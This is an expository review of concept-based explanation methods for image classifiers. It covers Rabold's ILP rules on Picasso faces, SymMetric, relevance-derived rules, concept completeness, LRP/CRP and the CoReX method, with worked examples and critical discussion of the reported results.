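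Clustering also has a technical advantage, according to Rabold and colleagues. A linear classifier separates "eye" from "not eye" by a plane in the space of activations, and if there is a gap between the two groups, many planes fit equally well. Two training runs for the same concept can then produce different concept vectors. The researchers reduced this problem by training several classifiers and averaging them. If each one measures the signed distance of v from its plane as d_i(v) = ⟨w_i, v⟩ − t_i, with w_i scaled to length 1, then the average

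(1/N) Σ d_i(v) = ⟨w̄, v⟩ − t̄

is again a linear classifier, with w̄ and t̄ as the mean weights and the mean threshold. Without the scaling, classifiers with longer vectors would dominate.

Averaging still gives one vector per concept for all images. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compared this approach with computing a separate vector for each image. These vectors can differ when the concept looks different across images.

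### From masks to facts

The 2020 method gives a global explanation and runs as follows:

1. Train a concept classifier for every concept that the rules may mention, and keep the layer in which it works best.
2. Pick a sample of images and record the network's answer for each one.
3. Compute the masks for every image in the sample and reduce each mask to one point.
4. Work out the spatial relations between the points.
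5. Write parts and relations down as facts, and run Aleph with the network's answers as labels.

For the first step, Rabold and colleagues modified Net2Vec. Their classifier takes in a window of neighbouring positions large enough to cover a whole nose or mouth, so that it doesn't respond to just a fragment. This requires all instances of a concept to be roughly the same size.

A mask may consist of several separate blobs. In the third step, the program keeps only the largest and takes the middle of its extent, x = (x_min + x_max) / 2 and y = (y_min + y_max) / 2. For eyes, it keeps the two largest.

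The relations depend on the horizontal distance Δx and the vertical distance Δy between two points. A part counts as above another if it is higher and the sideways offset is at most double the vertical one. The other relations follow the same pattern:

| Relation | Direction | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| top_of(A,B) | A is higher than B | \|Δx\| ≤ 2·\|Δy\| |
| bottom_of(A,B) | A is lower than B | \|Δx\| ≤ 2·\|Δy\| |
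| left_of(A,B) | A is further left than B | \|Δy\| ≤ 2·\|Δx\| |
| right_of(A,B) | A is further right than B | \|Δy\| ≤ 2·\|Δx\| |

These definitions overlap, so a part that lies diagonally from another stands in two relations to it. Take a face with an eye 32 pixels to the left of the nose and 40 pixels above it, and a mouth 40 pixels below the nose. The eye is both above the nose and left of it. It is also above the mouth, but not left of it, since the vertical distance of 80 pixels is more than double 32. The program would record:

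```
contains(e1,p1).   isa(p1,eye).
contains(e1,p2).   isa(p2,nose).
contains(e1,p3).   isa(p3,mouth).
top_of(p1,p2).     left_of(p1,p2).
top_of(p1,p3).     top_of(p2,p3).
```

It omits `right_of` and `bottom_of`, because "the nose is right of the eye" adds nothing to "the eye is left of the nose".

### The Picasso faces

To test the method, the researchers needed pictures in which the class depended only on how the parts were arranged. They started from FASSEG, a collection of frontal face photographs with the eyes, nose and mouth marked. They cut these features out, covered the gaps with a skin-like texture, and pasted features from a common pool onto the blank faces. In the resulting Picasso data set, faces in the positive class have every feature in its usual place, while those in the negative class have the features mixed up, so that an eye may appear where the nose should be.

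Every picture has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a network can't separate the classes by checking which parts are present. Positive and negative pictures both consist of pasted features, so traces of editing don't reveal the class either. Swapping the left and right eyes does not produce a negative example, because they count as the same.

The researchers used three networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs: AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50. They retrained the final layers of each on 18,002 Picasso pictures. All three then correctly classified more than 99% of 1,998 test pictures, half of which showed normal faces and half mixed-up ones.

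The concept classifiers needed far fewer pictures: 452 with marked features for training and validation, and 48 for testing. For each concept and layer, the researchers trained 15 classifiers and averaged them. The best layers gave these set IoU scores:

| Network | Nose | Mouth | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.272 |
| VGG16 | 0.332 | 0.296 | 0.350 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.264 | 0.237 | 0.302 |

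These masks are rough. If the predicted and correct masks are equally large, they share about 37% of their area at a score of 0.228 and about 52% at 0.350. The researchers attribute part of the error to the coarse grids of the inner layers. Precision matters less for the rules, because the program reduces each mask to its midpoint. A mask twice as large as the nose still has its midpoint on the nose if it spreads evenly in all directions.

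The researchers gave Aleph 100 of the 1,998 test pictures, taking from each predicted class the 50 with scores closest to 0.5, the boundary between "face" and "not a face". Rabold explains that such pictures resemble near misses, examples that would change class if a few details were different, and so should show the network's boundary most clearly. But the selected scores included the extremes, 0 and 1. If a picture with a score of 1 is among the 50 least certain faces, almost all the remaining faces must also score about 1. There were too few borderline pictures to fill the sample, so part of it consisted of clear-cut cases.

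For VGG16, Aleph learned a single rule. With descriptive names for its variables, it reads:

```
face(X) :- contains(X,Nose), isa(Nose,nose),
           contains(X,Mouth), isa(Mouth,mouth),
           contains(X,Part),
           top_of(Part,Nose), top_of(Nose,Mouth).
```

A picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. The rule for ResNeXt-50 was the same. For AlexNet, Aleph found a different one:

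```
face(X) :- contains(X,Nose), isa(Nose,nose),
           contains(X,Mouth), isa(Mouth,mouth),
           contains(X,Part), top_of(Part,Mouth),
           top_of(Part,Nose), left_of(Part,Nose).
```

Here some part has to be above the mouth, above the nose and left of the nose.

Rabold and colleagues then compared the rules with the networks on 1,998 test pictures, apparently the same ones from which they had drawn the 100. The rules disagreed with VGG16 on 8 pictures (99.60% fidelity), with AlexNet on 19 (99.05%) and with ResNeXt-50 on 5 (99.75%). These figures are less impressive than they look because the data are so regular that any rule that identifies normal faces will agree with a network that does the same.

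### What the rules leave out

None of the rules mentions an eye. In the rule for VGG16, `Part` can be anything above the nose. A reader has to work out that it must be an eye, because the mouth is below the nose, there is only one nose, and the eyes are the only other parts in the data.

Aleph could stop there because the rule already picks out the normal arrangement. Each picture has four places for features: two at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. Two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill them in twelve ways, only one of which is a normal face. The rule requires the nose to have something above it and the mouth below it, so the nose must be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, which leaves the top two places for the eyes. Adding `isa(Part,eye)` would make the rule longer without changing how it classifies any of the twelve arrangements.

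The rule is thus a correct test for this data set but a poor description of a face. It would accept a picture with one eye, or with one eye above the nose and the other on the chin, because the data contain no such pictures. If the researchers had also trained a classifier for eyebrows, an eyebrow above the nose would satisfy the rule as well as an eye. The absence of the word "eye" from the rule also doesn't show that VGG16 ignores eyes. A network that relied only on the eyes and one that relied only on the nose and mouth could give the same answers on most of these pictures, and Aleph could not distinguish them.

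AlexNet's rule also fails to require the nose to be above the mouth. If the nose and mouth swap places and the eyes stay in their normal positions, the left eye is still above both, but whether it counts as left of the lowered nose depends on how far apart the eyes are. In the example with offsets of 32 and 80 pixels it would not, so the rule would correctly reject the picture, but the rule would accept the same swap in a face with widely spaced eyes. This may be one reason AlexNet's rule had the most disagreements, although badly placed masks could also explain them.

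Finally, the explanation has no heatmap. The masks show where a layer contains information about a nose, but they don't measure how much the nose contributed to the decision. Rabold writes that attribution methods were deliberately left out so that experts could decide which concepts to extract. Aleph's rule could therefore include only parts that people had thought important, whether or not the network relied on them.

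### SymMetric

In 2022 Rabold returned to heatmaps with a method called SymMetric, which was also meant to save labour. The Picasso experiment had relied on 500 pictures marked pixel by pixel, and a hospital or factory is unlikely to have such markings for its own images. SymMetric explains a single decision, and the user has to label only a few small patches.

The method starts by collecting images that the network treats as similar to the one being explained. Two images count as similar if they produce similar activations just before the network's final layers, even if their pixels differ. Grad-CAM then finds the K most important positions in one layer for each image. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image and has its own vector of activations. The user lists the concepts, looks at the patches from a few of the images and assigns a concept to each patch, discarding those that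 fit none.

In the main test, Rabold used a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, 20 pictures of cats, and the concepts "eye", "ear" and "whiskers". K was 10, and Rabold labelled the patches of only four pictures, at most 40 in total.

To spread these labels to the other 16 pictures, SymMetric uses metric learning, which adapts the measure of distance to the labels. The learned distance between two vectors x and y is

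D′(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y) )

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. Training changes M so that patches with the same label move closer together and patches with different labels move apart. For example, two patches of eyes may differ in many filters that respond to fur colour, and a suitable M gives these filters less influence. SymMetric applies the same transformation to the unlabelled patches and sorts all of them into as many clusters as there are concepts. Each cluster takes the name of the labelled group it resembles most.

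The program can then locate a concept in any of the pictures by finding the position whose vector is most similar to the centre of the cluster. Rabold measured this similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is at most 1) in the pictures without labels:

| | Eye | Ear | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without metric learning | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| With metric learning | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

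All three values rose, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, while the standard deviations across pictures were 0.06 to 0.12. The measure is also indirect. Metric learning is designed to bring vectors with the same label together, so some increase in similarity is expected, and a higher value does not prove that the chosen patch shows an eye. Counting how often the program pointed to the right part of the cat would have been a better test.

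SymMetric used the cat pictures to test how well the labels spread. To learn rules, it went back to the Picasso faces, again with patches from four of 20 pictures labelled by hand. Aleph learned rules that placed a nose between two other parts. As in 2020, the rules did not name those two parts, but matching them to the picture being explained showed that one was an eye and the other the mouth.

SymMetric links the heatmap to the rule more loosely than this outline suggests. Grad-CAM determines which patches the user labels and which form the clusters. When the program later looks for an eye, it searches the whole picture, including regions that Grad-CAM did not highlight. It always returns the best match, however poor. If a cat's whiskers were out of view, the program would still mark a point for them, so the facts can show how parts are arranged but not whether one is missing. This caused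 no problems with the Picasso faces, where every part is always present.

### Learning from relevance scores directly

Relevance can also be used to choose Aleph's positive examples. Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, tried this on Kandinsky figures, simple pictures of coloured shapes on a grey background. Some figures are symmetrical about a vertical axis and others are not. The researchers described each figure as a graph, with the shapes as nodes and the lines between them as edges. A graph neural network, which takes graphs as input instead of pixel grids, could then learn to separate the two classes.

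Finzel and colleagues divided the graphs into subgraphs and added up the relevance of the nodes and edges in each one. Subgraphs at or above a threshold became positive examples, and the rest became negative. Aleph therefore searched for what the relevant subgraphs had in common, whichever class they came from. The resulting rules do not imitate the network's answers, and the researchers state that they did not intend to build a surrogate.

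The choice of threshold changed the rules. With a threshold of 0.25, one rule, which covered 98 subgraphs from symmetrical figures, required one of the shapes to be yellow. Colour has nothing to do with symmetry, but there were too few negative examples to exclude this condition. With a threshold of 0.55, which split the 216 subgraphs most evenly, a comparable rule used only the shapes' positions.

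The experiment did not use a trained network, however. The researchers assigned the relevance scores themselves, based on what a person would expect from a network that had learned to recognise symmetry. For example, they gave horizontal lines between shapes more relevance in symmetrical figures, and gave colours little relevance. The study therefore shows that Aleph can recover ideas that people have built into the scores. Scores from a real network would be noisier and might give weight to colour.

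### Whether the concepts are enough

Every rule in the Picasso experiment consists of words that people chose beforehand. If VGG16 had relied on the shadow under the nose, Aleph could not have included it in a rule. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their concepts were complete, and that the concepts may not match the features the network uses.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure this. They split the network into a first part, which computes a layer's activations, and a second part h, which turns these activations into class scores. They then discard the activations and keep only the concept scores v_c(x), which record how strongly each concept appears at each position. A small additional network g tries to rebuild the activations from these scores, and h classifies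 the result. The completeness of a set of concepts is

η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r)

where a_c is the best accuracy that any g can achieve, a_f is the accuracy of the intact network, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right for 95% of the images in a task with two equally common classes, and the concepts alone allow 80%, then η = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 0.67. About a third of the network's advantage over guessing depends on something that the concepts don't capture.

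The Picasso faces show why positions have to be part of the concept scores. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) considers a single concept that is either present or absent in an image, and a classifier that answers yes or no. The accuracy is then what one would get by always giving the classifier's more frequent answer for images with the concept, and its more frequent answer for images without it. Every Picasso picture has a nose, and half of them are normal faces, so knowing that a nose is present gives an accuracy of only 50%, the same as guessing.

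Even a complete set of concepts may not be enough to learn a good rule, because Aleph receives less information than g does. The facts Aleph receives reduce each mask to a point and each pair of points to a few relations. A network that responded to the exact distance between the eyes might have a complete set of concepts, but no rule built from `left_of` and `top_of` could express what it does.

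When completeness is low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users label more concepts. Rabold and colleagues similarly propose starting with a much larger set of concepts from the relevant field and relying on ILP to reject the irrelevant ones. This keeps the rules readable, but every concept needs labelled examples, and a larger vocabulary gives Aleph more combinations to search. Yeh and colleagues warn that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias, since people look for the features they expect to find.

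The completeness score may not even rise as users get closer to a full set of concepts. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a network's answer depends on whether the number of concepts present in an image is odd or even, and each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so completeness stays at zero as the user adds correct concepts, then jumps to 1 when the last is added.

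The other remedy that Rabold and colleagues propose is to mine the concepts from the network. Clustering does this, as does a method by Yeh and colleagues that searches for concept vectors with high completeness and favours those whose closest patches resemble one another. Mined concepts can include features that no expert would have listed, but they have no names. Readers can't interpret a rule such as "concept 17 is above concept 4" until someone has looked at the patches and named the concepts. If concept 17 consists mostly of eyes, along with some dark buttons, calling it "eye" makes the rule easy to read but hides that the network might accept a button.

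## How CoReX joins concept heatmaps to spatial rules (2024)

Clustering can find concepts that nobody chose in advance, but like Net2Vec it doesn't show whether a concept affected the decision. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme, Rabold and Schmid, 2024) presents CoReX (concept- and relation-based explainer), which avoids this problem by taking its concepts from relevance scores. CoReX treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a concept and computes a separate heatmap for it. It then works out how the highlighted regions are arranged and passes the result to Aleph as facts.

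### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to break down a classifier's output into the contributions of single pixels. This is easy for a linear model because its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so input x_i contributes w_i · x_i. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a generalisation of this idea to deep networks. LRP gives every input a relevance R_i such that the relevances add up to the output.

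LRP starts with the class score and works backwards, one layer at a time. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i, and w_ij the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i then contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions. The relevance of neuron i is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Each neuron j thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The shares add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, which is called the conservation property.

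A network with two pixels and two neurons, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Let the pixels have the values 2 and 1:

- A = 1.5 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 4
- B = 0 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 2
- score = 2 · A − 1 · B = 8 − 2 = 6

In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of (8/6) · 6 = 8 and B receives (−2/6) · 6 = −2. Pixel 1 supplied three quarters of A's activation, so it receives 6 of A's 8 units of relevance, and pixel 2 receives the other 2. All of B's activation came from pixel 2, so pixel 2 also receives B's −2.

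| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | −2 | 6 |

A heatmap shows only the last column, so it would colour pixel 1 and leave pixel 2 blank. This is correct in the sense that the score would still be 6 if pixel 2 were zero. But the heatmap doesn't show that pixel 2 influenced both neurons and that its effects cancelled out.

The basic rule has a weakness when z_j is close to zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, then z_j is 0.01 and their shares are 300 and −299. CoReX uses a variant called the ε-rule, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* also applies in one layer of its networks:

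R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 1, the two shares shrink to about 2.97 and −2.96. They no longer add up to 1, so conservation holds only approximately. Finzel and colleagues chose this variant because it keeps the strongest relevance and reduces noise.

### One heatmap for each filter

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compute the separate columns of such a table as well as the total. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), adds one factor to the basic rule:

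R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · δ_jc · R_j

The factor δ_jc is 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen filter c and 0 otherwise. It applies only in the layer that contains the filter, and below that layer the backward pass continues as usual. In the small example, choosing A gives the pixels values of 6 and 2, and choosing B gives them values of 0 and −2.

In a real network, a filter has an output at every position of its activation map. CRP keeps the filter's relevance at all of these positions and sets the relevance of every other filter to zero. Since the pass also starts from one class, the result is a heatmap for one filter and one class. Its values add up to the filter's relevance for the decision, just as A's column adds up to 8, so one can rank the filters of a layer by these sums.

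Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. When the researchers separated the filters, they found that the most relevant one responded to the dotted pattern on the bird's body.

A heatmap alone doesn't show that filter 210 responds to dots. To find out what a filter responds to, Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of images for those in which the filter had the highest relevance. This method, which they call relevance maximisation, can rank images by the filter's total relevance or by its highest relevance at any position. The program crops the best matches to the relevant region, and a person looks at the crops and names what the filter responds to.

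The older practice was to choose the images that activate a filter most strongly, but a filter can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the decision. In one version of VGG16, several filters seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images in which these filters were most relevant showed that the network used them for written characters, including a watermark that helped it recognise photographs of safes.

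In an online experiment, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a decision. Five groups of 25 people each saw one type of explanation. The group that saw CRP heatmaps with example images recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6%. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. But participants rated the CRP explanations as the least clear. They also knew what to look for, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have discovered the border on their own.

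### From heatmaps to facts

CoReX uses CRP to produce the background knowledge for a global surrogate. For a target class such as "teapot", it proceeds as follows:

1. The network classifies a sample of images. Those it assigns to the target class become positive examples, and the others become negative ones.
2. For each image, CRP computes the relevance of every filter for the target class, along with the filter's heatmap.
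3. A threshold removes the filters with low relevance.
4. For each remaining filter, the program takes the region of high relevance in the heatmap and fits a polygon to it.
5. It compares the polygons in pairs and records how they are arranged.
6. It writes the filters and relations down as Prolog facts.
7. Aleph learns rules from the examples and facts.

The threshold in step 3 is a quantile of the relevance scores, so it keeps a set share of them, whatever their size. A fixed cut-off would not carry over from one network to another, because a network with higher class scores has more relevance to distribute. The threshold also keeps the computation manageable. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, which form 261,632 ordered pairs. Keeping the top tenth leaves 51 filters and 2,550 pairs.

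The threshold can also remove a concept that the rules depend on. In one photograph of a teapot in front of a tree, the network recognised the teapot, but the spout was not among the most relevant concepts. It was therefore missing from the facts, and the rule that covered the most teapots could not apply. Finzel and colleagues suspect that the tree interfered.

Each remaining filter gets a sign. The fact `pos(t5,spout)` means that the spout filter had positive relevance in image t5, so what it responded to counted in favour of the class. With `neg`, it counted against the class. Finzel and colleagues read a negative sign as "this should not be here", and they point out that an image always has something at every position, even where the expected part is missing. Signs therefore let a rule include evidence against the class but, like any signed relevance, they cannot mark a missing part.

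The methods of 2020 and 2022 used four relations. CoReX has a much larger vocabulary:

| Set | Relations | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple alignment | `above_of`, `below_of`, `left_of`, `right_of` | which polygon's centre is higher or further to one side |
| Compass direction | eight directions such as `middle_right` and `top_left`, plus `center` | which sector around one polygon's centre the other polygon reaches into |
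| Nine-intersection model | `disjoint`, `touches`, `overlaps`, `equals`, `covers`, `covered_by`, `contains`, `within` | whether and how the two polygons meet |
| Distance | `close_to` | whether the gap is smaller than a set range |
| Surrounding | `amid_x`, `amid_y` | whether one concept lies between two regions of another |

The nine-intersection model comes from research on geographic databases. It divides each polygon into its interior, its boundary and the space outside it, and compares the three parts of one polygon with the three parts of the other. The nine results determine the relation. Two polygons are disjoint if neither their interiors nor their boundaries share a point, and they touch if only their boundaries meet.

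### The spout and the handle

Finzel and colleagues explain the method with a network that distinguishes teapots from vases. Suppose that in image t5, which is 224 pixels wide, the centre of the spout's polygon is 175 pixels from the left edge and 100 from the top. For the handle, the distances are 45 and 105 pixels. If both filters counted in favour of "teapot", the facts include:

```
pos(t5,spout).   pos(t5,handle).
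right_of(t5, pos(t5,spout), pos(t5,handle)).
above_of(t5, pos(t5,spout), pos(t5,handle)).
disjoint(t5, pos(t5,spout), pos(t5,handle)).
```

The spout counts as above the handle although it is only five pixels higher and 130 pixels to the side. Unlike the 2020 method, simple alignment sets no limit on the sideways offset, so almost any two parts stand in an `above_of` or `below_of` relation. Readers may therefore learn little about what the picture looks like from a rule that uses one of these relations.

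From many such images, Aleph can learn the rule:

```
is_class(A) :-
    right_of(A, pos(A,spout), pos(A,handle)).
```

A program then uses a fixed template to translate the rule into a sentence: an image shows a teapot if it contains a spout and a handle, both of which count in favour of the class, and the spout is to the right of the handle. To explain the classification of one photograph, CoReX can show the heatmaps of the two filters next to the sentence.

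The rule would not cover a teapot photographed with its spout on the left. Aleph would need another rule for that, and a reader who saw only the first rule might conclude that the direction mattered to the network. If most teapots in the sample face right, the rule may only reflect how people photograph teapots.

The nested notation also makes relational rules much easier to find. In the Picasso rules of 2020, stating that a nose was above a mouth took five conditions, whereas in CoReX a single condition covers the presence of both parts, their signs and their arrangement. Finzel and colleagues ran Aleph with its default settings, which allow three conditions in the body of a rule. However, a relation now counts as one condition, the same as a simple check for a spout. A spout might be enough to tell a teapot from a vase, but if the relational rule fits as well, Aleph has no basis for preferring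 the simpler one.

### Only the last convolutional layer

CRP works in any convolutional layer, but Finzel and colleagues used only the last one because its filters tend to respond to whole parts of objects, which suit rules better than edges and textures do. Building a hierarchy of concepts would require tracing relevance between layers, and the researchers knew of no thoroughly evaluated method for this in CNNs. Achtibat and colleagues had already sketched one, in which they traced the relevance of a late VGG16 filter that responded to animals on branches back to earlier filters for wood and for colourful feathers.

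That filter was in the last convolutional layer, from which CoReX takes its concepts. "Animal on branch" is an arrangement of two things, but CoReX would treat it as a single concept with a single polygon. A rule that only required this concept to be present would seem to ignore relations, although the network had detected one in an earlier layer.

The choice of layer creates a bigger problem in ResNet50, which Finzel and colleagues used for tissue images. ResNet50 averages each filter's activation map over all positions before its final layer, so that layer receives one number per filter and no positions. Moving the region where one filter responds from the left of another filter's region to its right would not change the score. A rule that places one of these filters to the right of another can therefore match the network's answers only because the arrangement correlates with something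 else that affects the score. VGG16 passes positions to its final layers, which can use them.

### Retraining only the final layers

Finzel and colleagues started from networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They adapted only the final layers to each task, assuming that the existing filters were general enough. The filters therefore stay the same, but their relevance changes because LRP depends on the weights in the layers above.

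One advantage is that filter 259 is the same detector in every VGG16 experiment, so a person who has named it once may be able to reuse the name. The arrangement also suits CoReX because no filter learned to detect a face with a mouth on its forehead, and the final layers had to distinguish normal from mixed-up faces using the existing filters. A network that had adapted all its layers might have developed a filter for mixed-up faces, and a rule about the positions of eyes and mouths would then describe that network less well.

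### One filter as one concept

CoReX relies on the assumption that a filter always stands for the same concept. Achtibat and colleagues also make this assumption but call it a simplification. Elsewhere in their paper, they write that sets of filters generally encode a concept, much as Fong and Vedaldi had argued.

A filter can also stand for several concepts. The filter that helped detect watermarks on photographs of safes was also relevant to pumas because of their whiskers and to spiderwebs because of their threads. Computing relevance for one class at a time reduces this ambiguity, since a name chosen for the filter from images of pumas would at least fit pumas.

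Conversely, filters that seem to detect the same thing may have different roles. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters that all responded to buttons and keys. When the network classified a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted in favour of that class and a filter for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were almost reversed. CoReX can record this difference with `pos` and `neg`, but a person who named all four filters "button" would make a meaningful rule confusing.

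### Names added by hand

In CoReX, Aleph learns rules about numbered filters before anyone names them. A person can then name each filter that appears in a rule by looking at its most relevant image regions. There were 6 to 44 such filters in the main experiments. In the 2020 method, people had to mark pictures by hand before Aleph could start.

Finzel and colleagues treated naming the concepts as optional. They used example images to check what the filters responded to and named concepts by majority vote for a few illustrations, but the published lists of rules use numbers. The rule that covered the most teapots reads "Teapot, if concept 27 is above of concept 311". The next rule requires concept 30 to be "middle right" of concept 9 and covered 89 pictures, while the one after it requires only "right" and covered 52. It is odd that the seemingly stricter rule covers more pictures, but the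 sentences leave out the `pos` and `neg` signs, so the rules may differ in a way the wording doesn't show.

The order of the terms can also cause confusion. In CoReX, `right_of(A,B)` means that A is right of B, while `middle_right(A,B)` means that B is to the right of A. A template that worded both as "A is right of B" would reverse the meaning of the second kind of rule.

### The four tasks

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four pairs of classes, chosen because the classes in each pair should share many concepts but arrange them differently. They measured the networks' performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the network finds).

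| Task | Network | Training / test images | F1, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso: normal and mixed-up faces | VGG16 | 18,002 / 1,998 | 0.993 / 0.992 |
| Adience: women and men | VGG16 | 9,942 / 2,252 | 0.991 / 0.870 |
| ImageNet: teapots and vases | VGG16 | 231 / 100 | 1.000 / 0.920 |
| PathMNIST: cancerous and healthy tissue | ResNet50 | 25,765 / 2,462 | 0.997 / 0.971 |

The Picasso pictures are the pasted faces from the 2020 experiment. Adience contains photographs of faces in everyday settings, and Finzel and colleagues expected the position of hair to differ between women and men because of its length. The teapot and vase images had no labels, so the researchers used the original VGG16 to label them. PathMNIST contains slides of colon tissue, each only 28 by 28 pixels. It has nine classes, and the researchers compared cancerous tissue with a mixture of the other eight.

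Only the Picasso task can't be solved by checking which parts are present. In the other tasks, a vase has no spout, and healthy tissue may lack something that cancerous tissue has. Finzel and colleagues call for more data sets in which the class depends on how the parts are arranged.

Aleph received a few hundred pictures from each task, sorted by the network's predictions. On the PathMNIST test slides, for example, the network classified 245 slides as cancerous, 238 of them correctly, and all 245 became positive examples. The other 251 became negative examples, including 12 cancerous slides that the network had missed.

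### How closely the rules matched the networks

For three of the tasks, Finzel and colleagues used Aleph to learn separate sets of rules for training and test images. For two of those three, they also swapped the target class.

| Images and target class | Positive / negative examples | Filters in the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 257 / 243 | 44 | 0.9860 |
| Picasso, test | 250 / 250 | 31 | 0.9980 |
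| Adience, training, women | 202 / 198 | 10 | 1.0000 |
| Adience, training, men | 198 / 202 | 9 | 1.0000 |
| Adience, test, women | 215 / 185 | 10 | 0.9975 |
| Adience, test, men | 185 / 215 | 6 | 0.9975 |
| Teapots | 161 / 170 | 10 | 0.9970 |
| Vases | 170 / 161 | 13 | 0.9970 |
| PathMNIST, training | 250 / 246 | 6 | 1.0000 |
| PathMNIST, test | 245 / 251 | 7 | 0.9980 |

The rules disagreed with the network on seven Picasso training pictures and on at most one picture in every other test. This is very high fidelity, but Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same pictures from which Aleph had learned the rules. The pictures in the "test" rows were held out when training the network, not when learning the rules. The 2020 study was stricter because Aleph had not learned from most of its test pictures.

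The facts also contain information about the network's answer, because CRP starts from the score for the target class and the relevances add up to roughly that score. When the network gives "female" a high score, more filters are likely to have positive signs than when the score is low. A rule about signs can therefore reproduce the network's answer partly by using this information. The 2020 masks didn't have this problem, since the position of a nose in a mask does not depend on the class score.

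The rules for the Picasso faces are also much harder to read than those from 2020, when Aleph described VGG16 with one three-part rule. With CoReX, the rule that covered the most training pictures applied to only 44 of them, and the rules together used 44 filters. Many pictures each matched a unique combination of rules. Splitting each feature among many filters is a likely cause. If one filter responds to dark eyes and another to light ones, Aleph needs separate rules for what a person would call the same arrangement.

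On the other tasks, fewer rules covered more pictures. One rule applied to 169 of the 215 test photographs that the network had labelled as women. When people named the filters, the most typical group of photographs turned out to share the relation "eyes above a smiling mouth". This suggests that the network associated smiling with women.

But the spatial relation may have contributed little. All upright faces have eyes above the mouth, so the informative part of that rule is "smiling". Among the test rules for men, the most common placed concept 259 above concept 417 and covered 144 photographs, while another placed 259 below 417 and covered 25. If opposite arrangements lead to the same class, the presence of the two filters, or their signs, probably matters more than their order.

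### Switching off the filters

To check whether the network depended on the filters in the rules, Finzel and colleagues switched filters off by setting their outputs to zero. They first switched off only the filters that never appeared in the background knowledge and measured F1. Then they switched off the filters in the rules as well and measured F1 again. If those filters were important, F1 should be lower the second time.

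| Images and target class | Unused filters off | F1 | Rule filters also off | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 164 | 0.9921 | 208 | 0.2985 |
| Picasso, test | 162 | 0.9924 | 193 | 0.6689 |
| Adience, training, women | 8 | 0.9913 | 18 | 0.9437 |
| Adience, training, men | 8 | 0.9913 | 17 | 0.9896 |
| Adience, test, women | 5 | 0.8708 | 15 | 0.8079 |
| Adience, test, men | 5 | 0.8708 | 11 | 0.8673 |
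| Teapots | 14 | 1.0000 | 24 | 1.0000 |
| Vases | 14 | 1.0000 | 27 | 1.0000 |
| PathMNIST, training | 1,378 | 0.9873 | 1,384 | 0.9872 |
| PathMNIST, test | 1,367 | 0.9367 | 1,374 | 0.9367 |

The Picasso network lost its ability to tell the classes apart. Half of the test pictures are normal faces, so a program that called every picture a face would also score the network's 0.67, which makes the comparison with 0.30 misleading. The network still worked without a third of its filters but failed when it lost another 31 or 44. This is the best evidence among the CoReX results that the network needed the filters named in the rules.

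The effect was small for Adience and absent for teapots and vases. The network classified all the teapots and vases in its training set correctly, and it still did so with 24 or 27 filters switched off. F1 changes only when the network changes an answer, so a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.6 would not affect it. The filters in the rules may have been important but replaceable by others, or they may never have mattered much.

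For PathMNIST, the filters that CoReX treated as irrelevant had more influence than those in the rules. Masking 1,367 supposedly irrelevant filters lowered F1 on the test slides from 0.971 to 0.937, and masking the seven in the rules made no further difference. The discarded filters had an effect together, though each may have had little relevance in any one image.

Finzel and colleagues concluded that the results largely support their hypothesis. They noted that the filters in the most widely applicable rules usually ranked among the most relevant fifth. They also argued that the arrangement of the concepts contributes to the network's performance, because some less relevant filters appear in rules alongside more important ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, since masking removes filters but doesn't test the relations between them.

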